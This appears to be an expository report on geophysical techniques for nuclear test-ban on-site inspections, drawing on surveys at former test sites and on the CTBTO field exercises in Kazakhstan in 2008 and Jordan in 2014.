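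At Folkestone, the resistivity tomography instrument recorded all 5,621 planned readings on each line. The survey showed the geology in detail, but Gaya-Pique and colleagues do not say that it detected the tunnels. Depth alone does not explain the lack of a reported detection, because the longer line was most sensitive down to about 170 to 200 metres. The tunnels were probably too narrow. By the formula for a long passage, the two tunnels together would raise the apparent resistivity by 0.7 percent, which is below the 3 percent error limit the crew had set.

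The active seismic survey gave the most direct detection. A vibrator swept from 6 to 160 hertz in 20 seconds, three times at each point, and 276 receivers 1.5 metres apart recorded the waves. The crew produced compressional and shear waves on one line and only shear waves on the other. A tunnel scatters waves in all directions, and the scattered wave reaches the receivers directly above before those on either side, which makes a recognisable arch in the data called a diffraction. Koivisto and colleagues identified diffractions from the tunnels in both kinds of wave. Refracted waves could not be used to find the tunnels because, according to Brodic and colleagues, they did not reach that depth.

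Brodic and colleagues also looked for the tunnels in 18 hours of passive recordings. They compared each receiver's recording with delayed copies of itself, which can bring out echoes hidden in the noise. They found possible diffractions in the same places as in the active survey. But the recordings changed with the traffic in the tunnels, so passing trains may have helped to reveal the tunnels, and a sealed cavity left by an explosion would lack that help.

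Brodic and colleagues tried the same analysis on data from a 2024 rehearsal near Gyöngyös in northern Hungary, where the crew followed the search procedure of a real inspection. The site had mine workings 100 to 200 metres below steep, densely forested ground. Using a sledgehammer and 181 receivers along a single line, the crew recorded an abrupt change in wave speed near the mine tunnels and a break in the reflections. The 42 hours of passive recordings contained no clear sign of the tunnels. Brodic and colleagues describe the Hungarian results as more ambiguous because of the terrain and the complicated geology. They could mark the tunnels on their cross-sections only because they already knew the locations.

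## Magnetic mapping and ground-penetrating radar at former test sites

An underground nuclear test needs a shaft or tunnel to hold the device, usually with a steel lining and cables to record the result. Magnetic mapping and ground-penetrating radar are much better at finding the remains of these near the surface than at finding the cavity left by the explosion. Inspectors cannot use either method on the ground before the continuation period. The crews at the Rotmoos caves and the Folkestone tunnels had no test equipment to find, because nobody had set off a nuclear device at either site.

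### Steel in the Earth's magnetic field

A magnetometer measures magnetic field strength in nanoteslas (nT). The Earth's field in Nevada is about 51,000 nT. Iron and most steel become magnetized in that field, so each piece causes a small local rise or fall in the reading. CLU-IN, a US government website on cleaning up contaminated land, lists iron, steel, cobalt and nickel as metals a magnetometer can detect. Magnetometers cannot detect aluminium, copper, brass, titanium or stainless steel, so a copper cable shows up only if it has steel armour.

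The Earth's magnetic field changes during the day, so surveyors leave a second magnetometer in one place and subtract the changes it records from the survey readings. A gradiometer doesn't need this correction because it measures the difference between two sensors a fixed distance apart, usually one above the other. Daily changes affect both sensors equally and cancel out. Most of the field from deep, broad layers of rock cancels too, which leaves mainly the signal from small objects nearby.

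A compact steel object acts like a short bar magnet. From a distance its two poles nearly cancel each other, so the field falls with the cube of distance. Directly above an upright magnet it is

$$B = \frac{\mu_0\, m}{2\pi r^3}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the magnetic constant, $m$ is the object's magnetic moment (its strength as a magnet) and $r$ is the distance. A steel drum might have a moment of about 20 ampere square metres. At 2 metres it adds 500 nT, which is hard to miss, but at 20 metres it adds only 0.5 nT. A gradiometer's signal falls even faster, with the fourth power of distance. A truck with 25 times the drum's moment would add about 12 nT at 20 metres.

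Finding small objects takes a lot of walking because the survey lines must be close together. *Geophysical Investigation for Buried Drums* (DeReamer and Pierce, 2018) describes a search of 100 acres (40 hectares) for single drums buried up to 10 feet (3 metres) deep. Field tests showed that gradiometer readings five feet (1.5 metres) apart worked best. Lines at that spacing would total about 265 kilometres over the 100 acres, or about 660 kilometres per square kilometre.

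A long steel casing can be detected from much farther away than a drum. Its poles are far apart, so near either end the field falls only with the square of distance. Nelson (1990), in *Borehole Magnetometry*, lowered a magnetometer into two boreholes at the Nevada Test Site, 20 and 25 metres from a shaft drilled for a nuclear device and partly lined with steel. The liner was clearly detectable from both boreholes. Nelson estimated that its poles were about ten times as strong as those of the most magnetic oil-well casing in an earlier survey, because the liner's steel cross-section was about ten times as large.

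In Nelson's model, the liner turns a compass needle by just over 8 degrees at 12 metres, which corresponds to about 3,300 nT. Because the field from the upper end of such a liner falls with the square of distance, it would add about 200 nT at 50 metres, 50 nT at 100 metres and 12 nT at 200 metres. If the inspected state agreed to an aerial magnetic survey, an aircraft 50 metres up could detect a liner that reached the surface, but not a drum, which would add only 0.03 nT at that height.

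### Magnetic rock

Volcanic rock can produce signals as strong as these. As the rock cools, its iron minerals become magnetized in the direction of the Earth's field. The field has reversed many times, so some layers strengthen today's field and others weaken it. The US Geological Survey (USGS) uses these reversals to explain why flat layers of volcanic rock in Nevada can produce both strong magnetic highs and lows.

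In September 2010, a USGS team surveyed the ground near the sites of two old Nevada tests, Milk Shake and Pin Stripe. *A Ground-Based Magnetic Survey of Frenchman Flat, Nevada National Security Site* (Phillips, Burton and colleagues, 2014) describes the results. The team wanted to map a buried lava flow and some faults to help decide where to drill wells for monitoring contaminated groundwater, and was not looking for traces of the explosions. The operator carried a magnetometer on a backpack, with the sensor 2.1 metres above the ground on an aluminium pole to keep it away from the electronics.

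The loose sediment there consists largely of volcanic debris, which produced constant noise of 10 to 20 nT. The team had hoped to locate the faults by abrupt changes in the magnetic field, but such changes appeared almost everywhere. The lava flow was easier to find because it is wide and strongly magnetic, though it is only 9 to 21 metres thick and nearly 300 metres down where wells have reached it.

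To reduce the noise, Phillips and colleagues calculated what the magnetic field would be 200 feet (61 metres) higher up. This suits a search for lava, but it smooths away the signals from pipes and drums an inspector would be looking for. Even then, signals from many shallow sources remained, and Phillips and colleagues could not tell whether these sources were faults, old stream channels, uneven terrain or magnetic objects.

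A cavity has little effect on the magnetic field, even in magnetic rock. The more magnetic volcanic tuffs in Nevada have a magnetization of about 1.5 amperes per metre. Removing 15,000 cubic metres of such rock at a depth of 200 metres, as in the one-kiloton example, changes the field at the surface by about 0.6 nT. A rubble chimney is a somewhat better target, because the blocks turn as they fall and their magnetism no longer lines up. If an 85-metre chimney above the example cavity lost all its net magnetization, the field would change by 5 or 6 nT. That is still below the noise at Frenchman Flat, although the change would be broad and smooth, which makes it easier to separate from noise than a narrow one.

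### Radar pulses in the ground

Ground-penetrating radar sends short pulses of radio waves into the ground from an antenna that the operator moves along the surface. Part of each pulse reflects wherever the electrical properties of the ground change, such as at a tunnel roof or the edge of a refilled pit. The instrument measures the time $t$ until the echo returns, and the depth $d$ is

$$d = \frac{v\,t}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

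where $v$ is the speed of the wave in the ground, $c$ is the speed of light and $\varepsilon$ is the ground's relative permittivity, which rises steeply with its water content.

*Unsupervised detection of underground tunnels in ground-penetrating radar using depth-restricted reconstruction scoring* (Junaid, Khan and Ahmed, 2026) describes a 250-megahertz radar survey of three small tunnels dug by hand for the study under farmland in Islamabad. The waves travelled at 0.085 metres per nanosecond, and echoes from the roof of one tunnel came back after 20 to 33 nanoseconds, so the roof was between 0.85 and 1.4 metres down. A surveyor who assumed a speed of 0.15 metres per nanosecond, which is typical of dry sand, would have put it at 1.5 to 2.5 metres.

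Lower frequencies usually reach deeper but show less detail. In this soil, a 250-megahertz wave is 34 centimetres long and a 25-megahertz wave is 3.4 metres long. The tunnels were at most 0.6 metres wide, so they would barely have shown up at 25 megahertz.

The radar's range depends mainly on how well the ground conducts electricity, because the wave drives currents that turn its energy into heat. The loss in decibels per metre is roughly $1.64\,\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is the conductivity in millisiemens per metre and $\varepsilon$ is the relative permittivity. Wet clay with a conductivity of 100 and a permittivity of 25 weakens the wave by 33 decibels per metre. A round trip to a target 2 metres down loses about 130 decibels, which leaves less than a trillionth of the energy, and few instruments could detect such an echo. Dry granite with a conductivity of 0.1 and a permittivity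 of 5 weakens the wave by only 0.07 decibels per metre, so a round trip to 20 metres loses only half the energy. Cracks scatter some of the rest, and radar in dry rock typically reaches tens of metres. Cold ice absorbs so little that low-frequency radar can measure ice sheets kilometres thick.

The other two tunnels in Islamabad had roofs about 1.5 and 2 metres down, and neither produced a clear echo. They were slightly narrower than the first tunnel, and the soil at one was wet from irrigation, so depth may not be the only reason. At DeReamer and Pierce's site, clay severely limited both radar and electrical methods.

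For the shallow tunnel, Junaid and colleagues trained a program on surveys from before the digging and had it flag anything unusual in later ones. It detected the tunnel all 29 times a survey line crossed it. The best of the simple, untrained rules they tried missed nine. On irrigated ground nearby, the program raised false alarms in 9.3 percent of the short stretches of radar data it examined. Inspectors would have no earlier survey, but they could train the program on similar ground nearby.

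Radar can also find a filled-in shaft if the fill differs from the surrounding soil. In the Islamabad loam, the roof of an air-filled tunnel reflects about 56 percent of the wave's amplitude, while the edge of a pit refilled with dry sand would reflect about 25 percent. A pit refilled with its own soil would reflect less, but the radar might still show where the digging cut through natural layers.

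### Salut, 27 years later

Few weapons scientists tried geophysical methods over old tests, since they had no need to search for their own explosions. Sweeney and Mellors (2014), in *Application of Active Seismic and Electrical Methods*, report one of the first attempts in Nevada, at the site of Salut, a 1985 test that left no crater. They chose the site partly because cables, construction debris and steel-lined holes were still there.

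In July 2012, contractors measured electrical resistivity with electrodes along two lines, each about 2 kilometres long. The measurements reached a depth of about 150 metres, which was too shallow to detect the chimney. But the survey clearly detected some iron pipes lying on the ground and the steel casing at the top of the shaft, which was 2.4 metres wide and 43 metres long.

To reach deeper, the contractors drove currents through the ground at 15 frequencies from a transmitter 6 or 7 kilometres away. This method showed differences in the rock down to 700 metres, but the casing distorted the results, even along a line 40 metres from it. Sweeney and Mellors saw a zone of high resistivity 200 to 400 metres down that might have been the chimney, but in their summary they say more cautiously that the casing masked any sign of the chimney. They found no sign of the cavity at 600 metres.

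They also tried an active seismic survey. The vibrator truck had to stay about 250 metres from the point above the explosion in case the ground collapsed. A contractor's analysis of surface waves still pointed to a body of rock, more than 200 metres down, in which seismic waves travel slowly. The depth fits Pawloski's estimates for the top of the chimney, but the contractor knew where to expect the chimney.

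*Integrated Geophysical Analysis at a Legacy Test Site* (Yang, Mellors and colleagues, 2015) combined several surveys of Salut. The magnetic data located steel casings and pipes, and the gravity survey found a clear low near the explosion. A gravity low is plausible for such a large test. If the yield was 150 kilotons, the cavity would have had a radius of about 60 metres, and the missing tuff would weigh about 1.8 million tonnes. If the collapse spread the empty space evenly up the chimney, gravity at the surface would drop by about 70 microgals, ignoring the rock that the explosion pushed outward. The same calculation gave only 5.5 microgals for the one-kiloton cavity at 200 metres, so the result at Salut is weak evidence that a gravity survey could find a small test.

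Sweeney and Mellors expect a new cavity to hold hot melted rock and perhaps steam for months or years, which would make it conduct electricity well. After 27 years, the rubble at Salut was probably dry and resistive. Inspectors who arrived within weeks of a test might therefore have a better chance of detecting the cavity electrically, if it was shallow enough and no casing interfered.

### Casing and loosened ground at Soviet sites

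The strongest magnetic signal comes from Yakutia in Siberia, where Soviet engineers set off a 1.7-kiloton device called Crystal in October 1974. They placed it only 98 metres down so that the blast would heave up a ridge of earth for a dam. Artamonova and Shein (2025) report in *Modern state of the undeveloped near-surface disposal of special radioactive wastes* that scientists who visited in 1990 found a 12-metre piece of the shaft's casing that the explosion had pushed out. Workers later buried the site under a mound of rubble up to 20 metres high.

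*Magnetic anomalies at the site of the peaceful underground nuclear explosion "Crystal"* (Artamonova, Shein and colleagues, 2020) reports 5,323 magnetic readings over an area of 430 by 330 metres. The largest anomaly, up to 8,000 nT and 46 metres across, was directly above the shaft. A model of broken pieces of casing reproduced it well. The paper attributes the smaller anomalies to the casings of other wells, which the explosion had probably torn out and scattered. The survey easily detected the steel through the rubble but did not detect the cavity.

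At Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, seismic crews had more success finding damaged ground near the surface. When the shock wave from an explosion reaches the surface, it can lift the top layers of rock and drop them, leaving a spall zone. *Subsurface signatures, detected by active seismic surveys at the Semipalatinsk Test site* (2019) reports spall zones down to an average depth of 85 metres above explosions in drilled holes. It criticizes the usual models for inspections because they include only a cavity and the crushed rock around it. Belyashov, Shaitorov and Yefremov (2014), in *Application of Geophysical Techniques in Identifying UNE Signatures at Semipalatinsk Test Site*, also found fractures, faults and spall zones around a single explosion.

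In a conference abstract, Belyashov describes a refraction survey along eight parallel lines, 6 kilometres long and 500 metres apart. Near the explosion boreholes, seismic waves travelled 1 to 2 kilometres a second slower than normal through a disturbed layer 40 to 80 metres thick. The lines spanned about 21 square kilometres, far more than inspectors could cover with a detailed reflection survey. These results make spall a promising target, but the layer was thinner where the yield was smaller, and some tests at the site reached 150 kilotons. A small, deep test might produce no measurable spall.

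Even at Semipalatinsk, with hundreds of known explosions, finding the exact site of one can be difficult. *Test Site Usage for Effectiveness Check of New Detection Methods* (2019) attributes this to the depth of the explosions at Balapan, up to 500 metres, and to the mountains at Degelen.

### What a careful state could remove

*On-site Inspection Geophysical Techniques for the Detection and Identification of Subsurface Features* (Labak, 2017) presents CTBTO's case that shallow techniques can help identify man-made objects and that deeper ones can help identify the site of a violation, including by detecting cavities. The surveys at Salut and Crystal support the claim about man-made objects, at least where nobody has cleared them away. The evidence for detecting cavities is weaker. Sweeney and Mellors wrote that scientists still needed a better understanding of how well geophysical methods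 could detect cavities and rubble several hundred metres down.

A state testing in secret could pull out the upper casing or line the shaft with aluminium, which a magnetometer would miss but an electromagnetic survey might detect. It could also choose a place already full of metal. Alamar, Kessouri and colleagues warn in *Benchmark report on geophysics and non-intrusive investigation techniques* (2020) that buried services and overhead cables can degrade magnetic and electromagnetic data. In an old oilfield, an inspector might find dozens of steel casings unrelated to nuclear testing.

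The size of the casing could still be a clue. The American shafts were much wider than oil wells, partly because they had to hold measuring equipment as well as the device. An anomaly ten times as strong as an oil well's would be hard to explain in an oilfield, and would give inspectors a good reason to sample the soil gas around it. But a state with a small device that did not need many measurements could use a much narrower hole.

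## The 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan

In September 2008, the CTBTO held an integrated field exercise at Semipalatinsk, the first time it had tried out most of the treaty's techniques together. Its smaller exercises in Kazakhstan in 1999, 2002 and 2005 had each covered only part of an inspection. In 2008, a full-sized team of inspectors spent about three weeks on an invented case, while other experts played the officials of the inspected state.

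### Arcania and Fiducia

In the exercise's scenario, the International Monitoring System recorded a seismic event of magnitude 4.05 in the fictional country of Arcania on 22 August 2008. The event was in Arcania's old test zone, where the country had carried out more than 20 underground nuclear explosions before 1989. Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake some 20 kilometres away. Its neighbour and rival, Fiducia, did not believe this and requested an inspection, which the imaginary Executive Council approved on 27 August. According to *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* (Johnson, 2008), Fiducia supplemented the network's data with its own observations of unusually high military activity near the site and of caesium-137 a few days after the event. The caesium was weak evidence because old tests had contaminated ground nearby.

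The exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests, 340 of them underground, according to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The inspection area measured 40 by 25 kilometres, the largest the treaty allows, and contained about 30 boreholes from real tests. The organisers also planted about a dozen clues for the inspectors to find. They had prepared for three years, spent about $6 million and flown in 50 tonnes of equipment.

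Wang Jun of the CTBTO led the inspectors, and John Walker, a British arms control expert, led the Arcanians. Wang never had more than 40 inspectors in the field, the treaty's limit, but some were replaced during the exercise, so 47 or 49 took part in all (the CTBTO has published both figures). The organisers allowed 23 days instead of the treaty's 60, 17 of them for field work. The area had hardly any roads, and Kazakhstan's safety rules limited inspectors to six hours a day. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) gives a total of 353 hours of inspection work, which is what three or four groups would manage in 17 six-hour days.

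### Narrowing down the area

The inspectors landed in Almaty, spent nearly a day on a train and most of another on buses, and entered the inspection area on 4 September, 13 days after the supposed event. They had planned to fly over the area that day, but equipment checks took up the morning, and then rain and gales grounded the helicopter. The flight took place about three days late, and the whole initial period lasted only nine days.

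Inspectors looked from the air for freshly disturbed ground. CTBTO admits that the craters, boreholes and derelict buildings left by Soviet tests made this harder. The first overflight covered 764 kilometres. If the team had spread that distance evenly over the area, its flight lines would have been about 1.3 kilometres apart, too far to be sure of spotting a single covered borehole.

Even so, visual searches from the air and on the ground produced most of the leads. Inspectors saw a patch of scraped ground, and trucks and trailers beside a borehole where nobody was building anything. They found a new-looking concrete platform, about four metres across, on top of another borehole. An orange trailer and a tent stood in a remote spot for no obvious reason. All of these were planted clues, but the inspectors could not tell whether they were connected.

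The aftershock network was sensitive enough to locate some small blasts that local people apparently set off with only kilograms of explosive at the edge of the area on 10 and 11 September. But it recorded no aftershocks that helped locate the event of 22 August. *Testing the test-ban treaty* (Johnson, 2008) noted during the exercise that the evidence did not support Arcania's story of an earthquake either.

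The lack of aftershocks fit neither side's account. By Ford and Labak's formula, a magnitude 4 explosion in granite like Balapan's would have caused about 150 aftershocks above magnitude −1 in the nine days of recordings that the analysts screened. An average Californian earthquake of that size would have caused about 300. The analysts found at most 15 events of any kind inside the area. The simplest explanation is that the organisers had made up the event. In a real inspection, such a result would have strongly suggested that the team was searching in the wrong place.

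The radiation survey found several hotspots, most of which seemed to be contamination from Soviet nuclear tests, according to Johnson (2008), in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania*. The inspectors' readings matched a background survey made just before the exercise, so the instruments worked. But ISTC's *Developing and perfecting methods to detect venues of underground nuclear explosions*, a research proposal from a Kazakh radiation institute, estimates that about 80 percent of the explosion sites at Balapan have no more surface contamination than global fallout would leave. It adds that the ground there shows little or no deformation, and predicts that the usual inspection methods will do poorly for tests deeper than 500 metres. The institute was seeking support for its own new methods, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the existing ones.

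On 12 September, Wang's team filed its progress report. The team gave priority to three places but did not rule out any part of the area, because neither the clues nor the seismic data pointed clearly to one location. This annoyed the Arcanians, who had hoped the search would narrow. The imaginary Council let the inspection continue, and the geophysical work began on 14 September.

### What the geophysical surveys found

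Tuckwell, the lead geophysics inspector, describes this work in *Nuclear and present danger* (2009). His company had written the procedures that the team was testing, so he was not a neutral judge of how well they worked.

The team began with a magnetic survey, using a magnetometer hung from a helicopter to map the geology of places that had looked suspicious in the seismic recordings. The flights also covered a zone that Arcania had earlier closed to aircraft. Tuckwell reports that the survey found nothing untoward, so it gave the team no new place to search. Arms Control Today reports "very good results" over real test sites. Both accounts can be right, since the inspectors already knew that the Soviet Union had tested there.

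The magnetic flights totalled about 625 kilometres. If they covered most of the inspection area, as CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* states, the lines must have been more than a kilometre apart on average. Even the very large steel liner Nelson measured in Nevada would be hard to distinguish from natural magnetic variations from more than about 200 metres away. The survey could therefore show broad geological features but could easily have missed a cased shaft between two lines.

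Magnetometers on the ground were more useful. Arcania had failed to declare one borehole, which somebody had hastily covered with soil and plants. The geophysicists located it with magnetic and electrical resistivity measurements and called in the radiation specialists, who found no evidence of a recent test. This is the clearest case in the exercise of a geophysical survey changing the search. Tuckwell does not explain why the team surveyed that spot, but presumably something else had led the team to it.

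The geophysicists also took measurements at boreholes from real Soviet tests. The hidden borehole looked broadly similar to these, which Tuckwell took as a sign that Arcania could use it for a future test. At one site where a device had exploded about 30 years earlier, the electrical and magnetic measurements still showed changes that he attributes to the explosion's effects on the groundwater. This result is encouraging, but the team knew where the explosion had been, and it is hard to tell from his brief account how much the readings differed from those in undisturbed ground nearby.

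Inspectors also used ground-penetrating radar to look at the top five metres or so, and rows of electrodes to reach about 100 metres. To reach 500 metres or more, they generated electromagnetic fields and looked for anomalies in the ground's response. CTBTO describes how the team used these methods but not the results. Neither CTBTO nor Tuckwell reports an image of a cavity, although the area contained about 30 places to look for one.

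The exercise did not include gravity measurements, an active seismic survey or drilling, which are three of the most direct ways of confirming that a cavity exists. CTBTO (2008) had listed gravity among the planned techniques a month earlier. The organisers ruled out drilling because a single hole would have cost several million dollars.

Accounts of the sampling differ. Arms Control Today reports that the Kazakh hosts, possibly with the backing of the site's former operators in Russia, refused to let inspectors take soil samples or analyse the air samples they collected. The exercise's controllers had to invent results that fitted the real background readings. CTBTO, however, reports the first field analysis of argon-37 for an inspection. Inspectors drilled holes a metre deep, pumped the air into large plastic bags and took it to a Chinese-built detector at the base. Perhaps the team ran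 the detector while the controllers supplied the readings used in the exercise scenario. Wang said afterwards that if relevant radioactive material had been present, "we would have found" it, but an exercise with invented laboratory results cannot show that.

### Arguing with the Arcanians

Walker's team began objecting on the first day. It declared one large no-fly zone and another zone where aircraft had to stay low, and it closed several areas on the ground, citing national security, old contamination and unexploded shells. It also argued that the treaty entitled the inspectors to only one overflight, which was broadly correct. Arcania refused to admit Fiducia's representative, Colonel Ayam Aspay.

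At the base, Arcania's equipment specialist found containers with broken seals. The inspectors replied that many of the seals had broken after the equipment entered the country. The packing lists also did not match the team's equipment lists, so the Arcanians insisted on testing instruments before anyone could use them. The inspectors gave in and lost time. They could have avoided much of this argument by packing more carefully.

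The inspectors did better when they asked for extra flights to measure gamma radiation. After several rounds of talks, Arcania allowed these even over the no-fly zone, provided that nobody on board brought a camera or binoculars. The Arcanians considered putting blinds on the helicopter's windows but dropped the idea. This was a sensible bargain, because the inspectors got the readings they needed without a close look at anything on the ground.

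The most serious dispute came on 15 September. Arcania opened part of the area it had closed because of unexploded shells, but declared a restricted-access site there measuring 2 kilometres by 2, the largest the treaty allows. Walker then added his own conditions, requiring inspectors to stay at least 500 metres from three sides of the site and to approach it only by certain routes. Wang accepted the site but not the conditions. Walker told him, "Take it or leave it!", and Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day.

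Wang had the better legal argument, since the Protocol lets inspectors take their instruments right up to the boundary. But neither he nor the Director-General, whom he consulted by teleconference that evening, could force Arcania to comply. He settled for a gamma flight over the restricted site, which might have detected radioactive material that had leaked to the surface but could not show what was under the orange tent inside the site.

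Two disputes over information remained unresolved. The Arcanians wanted to comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna, and the inspectors disputed their right to do so. The two sides also could not agree whether, if inspectors accidentally recorded something outside their mandate, they should delete only the extra material or everything from that trip. If everything had to be deleted, a state could use a single stray photograph as an excuse to have a day's data deleted.

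On 21 September, the second-to-last day of field work, Walker let Wang visit the trailer and tent but kept him at a distance. When Wang asked for a soil sample, Walker collected it himself.

### No evidence of an explosion

The inspectors' final report did not support Fiducia's suspicion. They had found no relevant radioactive material or other sign of a recent nuclear explosion. In the story, Arcania had told the truth about the earthquake but was hiding that it had been preparing a nuclear test when the earthquake happened. The tent covered the borehole, the trailer was for the test's instruments, and a trench between them was for the cables.

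Wang called this scenario "very dubious". The treaty does not ban preparations for a test, and the organisers had told his team to look for signs of an explosion. Several nuclear-armed states also keep their test sites in working order, so inspectors could find similar equipment where nobody planned a test. Walker answered that a real search might well have nothing to find, and that the team would still have to investigate every suspicious object. He was right that false leads belong in a realistic exercise, but Wang's objection reveals a gap in the treaty, because inspectors could find a device ready to explode and the Council would have no violation of the test ban to act on.

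The negative result was weaker evidence than some of CTBTO's publicity suggested. Wang said that his team had presented facts and did "not give a definite judgment on the nature of the event". CTBTO's closing account called an earthquake the most probable cause, and by April 2009 a CTBTO brochure stated that the exercise had "confirmed" Arcania's claim. The organisers knew that the cause was an earthquake because they had written the scenario, but the inspectors had not confirmed it. They had no aftershocks from an earthquake, had never searched the restricted site freely, and had left out the gravity and active seismic surveys.

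The scenario contained no explosion, so the exercise mainly tested whether inspectors would raise a false alarm and could not test whether they would find an actual explosion. The inspectors did not raise a false alarm, despite the planted clues and decades of real contamination.

### Generators, data and the manual

Many of the practical lessons concerned ordinary equipment. Impurities in the local diesel repeatedly stopped the modern, computer-controlled generators and cut off the camp's electricity, while older Kazakh machines ran without trouble. The tents held up well, but the electric toilets, designed to burn waste, did not. States had donated some instruments only shortly before the exercise, so inspectors had to learn to use them in the field. Bad weather and the lack of roads also delayed the work more than the planners had expected.

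The volume of seismic data was another problem. Labak and colleagues report that the network collected 15 to 30 gigabytes a day, and that two to six people screened the recordings by hand, using automatic screening only for selected periods. Inspectors also had to combine seismic, radiation and visual findings quickly enough to plan the next day's trips. *On-site inspection data flow, information handling and management during IFE14* (2015) attributes the redesign of CTBTO's systems for handling such information to the lessons of 2008.

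A ban on satellite navigation turned out to be unnecessary. Some governments had wanted one because GPS would let inspectors record the exact positions of sensitive sites. The team used GPS throughout without any trouble, and many mobile phones already had it by 2008.

The exercise also gave diplomats something concrete to discuss in their talks on an operational manual for inspections. After years of work, their draft had reached 766 pages by 2005, with many points in dispute. For the exercise, they agreed on a 174-page test manual. Malcolm Coxhead, who led the drafting, hoped the experience would move the talks beyond "the very theoretical way of thinking". In December 2008, 79 people met in Baden, Austria, to discuss the exercise, and CTBTO later turned its review into an action plan.

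### Whether the exercise was too easy

One could object that the CTBTO learned little by rehearsing on a known test site with a helpful host, since a state that had just carried out a secret test would not help as much. Kazakhstan lent the inspectors a helicopter and pilots, and about 50 Kazakhs supported the camp. According to the CTBTO's *Integrated on-site inspection exercise in Kazakhstan reaches a successful conclusion*, 12 government ministries helped with the preparations.

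The organisers defended the exercise's design. In AP's *Exercise aims for system to detect nuclear blasts*, Walker argued that a real inspection could happen "in the middle of nowhere", and that the CTBTO needed to know how a remote site would affect the work. Coxhead pointed out that they could not set off a real nuclear explosion for the exercise, but the former test site did provide real traces for the instruments to measure. *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring* (Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to keep the data for a reference collection on the effects of nuclear explosions. The Kazakh hosts were helpful, but the people playing officials of Arcania, the fictional inspected state, were uncooperative.

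These answers are good on logistics, instruments and negotiating practice. They are less convincing on the search, because the geophysicists got their clearest readings of past explosions at places they already knew. The disputes were also milder than real ones might be, because Walker had no actual secret to protect and both sides wanted the exercise to finish.

Gordon MacLeod, who managed the next exercise, later called this one "only a test drive around the block" (IPS, *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test*, 2014). His description is fairer than CTBTO's 2009 claim that the exercise showed inspections to be a strong and reliable deterrent. A better test of deterrence would need a simulated explosion for the inspectors to find.

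## The exercises in Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026

The scenario for the CTBTO's second full-scale exercise included an explosion for the inspectors to find. The exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 on the Jordanian side of the Dead Sea, where 40 inspectors searched about 1,000 square kilometres of an invented country called Maridia. More than 200 experts from 44 countries took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment, three times as much as in Kazakhstan. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) is the most detailed public account. Mackby had been secretary of the treaty negotiations in Geneva and attended the exercise as a technical observer.

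Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, estimates the cost at $10.3 million, including donated equipment and services, but Mackby estimates $10 million from the CTBTO and another $10 million in money and donations from the European Union and ten countries.

### Rehearsing one stage at a time

The CTBTO had spent five years from 2009 practising parts of an inspection separately. It tried out methods in Austria, Finland, Hungary and Jordan, including infrared imaging from aircraft, and tested radios and satellite links to make sure that an inspected state could not listen in.

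Larger "build-up exercises" followed in 2012 and 2013, each covering particular stages of an inspection. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes the first two. In April 2012, staff rehearsed the launch by choosing a team, packing and certifying equipment and writing a first inspection plan, while the organisers supplied the Executive Council's decisions. That September, more than 90 people practised arriving in the country, setting up a base and drafting the final document. They used 65 tonnes of equipment and 17 tents, with help from Austrian soldiers. Participants thought the CTBTO's logistics had improved considerably since 2008 but wanted more work on safety and on equipment checks at the base. Equipment checks had already delayed the inspectors in Kazakhstan.

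The CTBTO planned 12 days of inspection work for the last build-up exercise, in May and June 2013. Gordon MacLeod, who managed the preparations, wanted the inspectors to choose their instruments by "search logic", in which the team writes down a question about a place, sends people to answer it and uses the answer to decide where to go next. In earlier trials it had been tempting to take an instrument into the field just to show that it worked.

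### Working backwards from a test

Nobody has ever tested a nuclear device in Jordan, so the organisers had to invent or manufacture all the evidence. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory led a group of experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, several of whom had worked on real nuclear tests. They started in November 2012 and considered 150 possible locations. MacLeod, of the CTBTO, says the planners first asked what signals the monitoring network would record from an actual test, then worked backwards from those signals to the conditions on the ground.

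In the scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months when the network recorded a magnitude 4 event in Maridia at 5:54 on the morning of 28 October. The network and a station belonging to neighbouring Alluvia then detected xenon-133 coming from Maridia. Maridia had an innocent explanation for both signals. Three tectonic plates meet in the region, so earthquakes are common. Maridia said the xenon came from a plant to the south-west that had been splitting uranium to make medical isotopes from 20 to 31 October. Real plants of this kind release xenon-133, which makes this a good cover story.

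A real test with those signals would also have left aftershocks, radioactive gas in the soil, the remains of a shaft or tunnel and signs of construction. The planners imitated all of these. *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques During the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the planners modelled the seismic recording of the main event and buried borehole casings and pipes for the geophysicists to find. They also altered patches of ground so that multispectral cameras, which record several bands of visible and infrared light, could detect freshly exposed surfaces and imported material. According to Mackby, the planners set off three chemical explosions to create real seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them.

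Alluvia requested an inspection five days after the event, and the imaginary Council approved it on 3 November. Field work began on 11 November, about nine days after the request and as late as the treaty allows. By then, about 16 percent of the xenon-133 from a real explosion on 28 October would have remained. The organisers shortened the initial period from 25 days to 10 and the continuation period to 13 days, which ran from 22 November to 4 December.

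### From the whole area to an old quarry

Before seeing the ground, the team studied satellite images and archives. Helicopters then flew over the whole area while inspectors with hand-held cameras looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere. Others set out seismometers and measured radiation. Each day, four or five groups drove into the mountains in convoys with Jordanian gendarmes.

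When the inspectors found a place worth a closer look, they outlined it on the map and numbered it. They called these outlines polygons, and by 20 November they had 29. According to their progress report, they carried out 137 missions in the initial period, including 35 visits to look at the ground as well as sampling and laboratory work. They concluded in the report that Maridia's explanation did not match what they had found, and the inspection continued.

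The team soon dropped some polygons in the south of the area, where it had found nothing of interest. Another overflight, more ground visits and a revised epicentre estimate from Vienna then led the team to lower the priority of most of the other southern polygons or drop them. By then the inspectors were concentrating on polygons 18 and 29.

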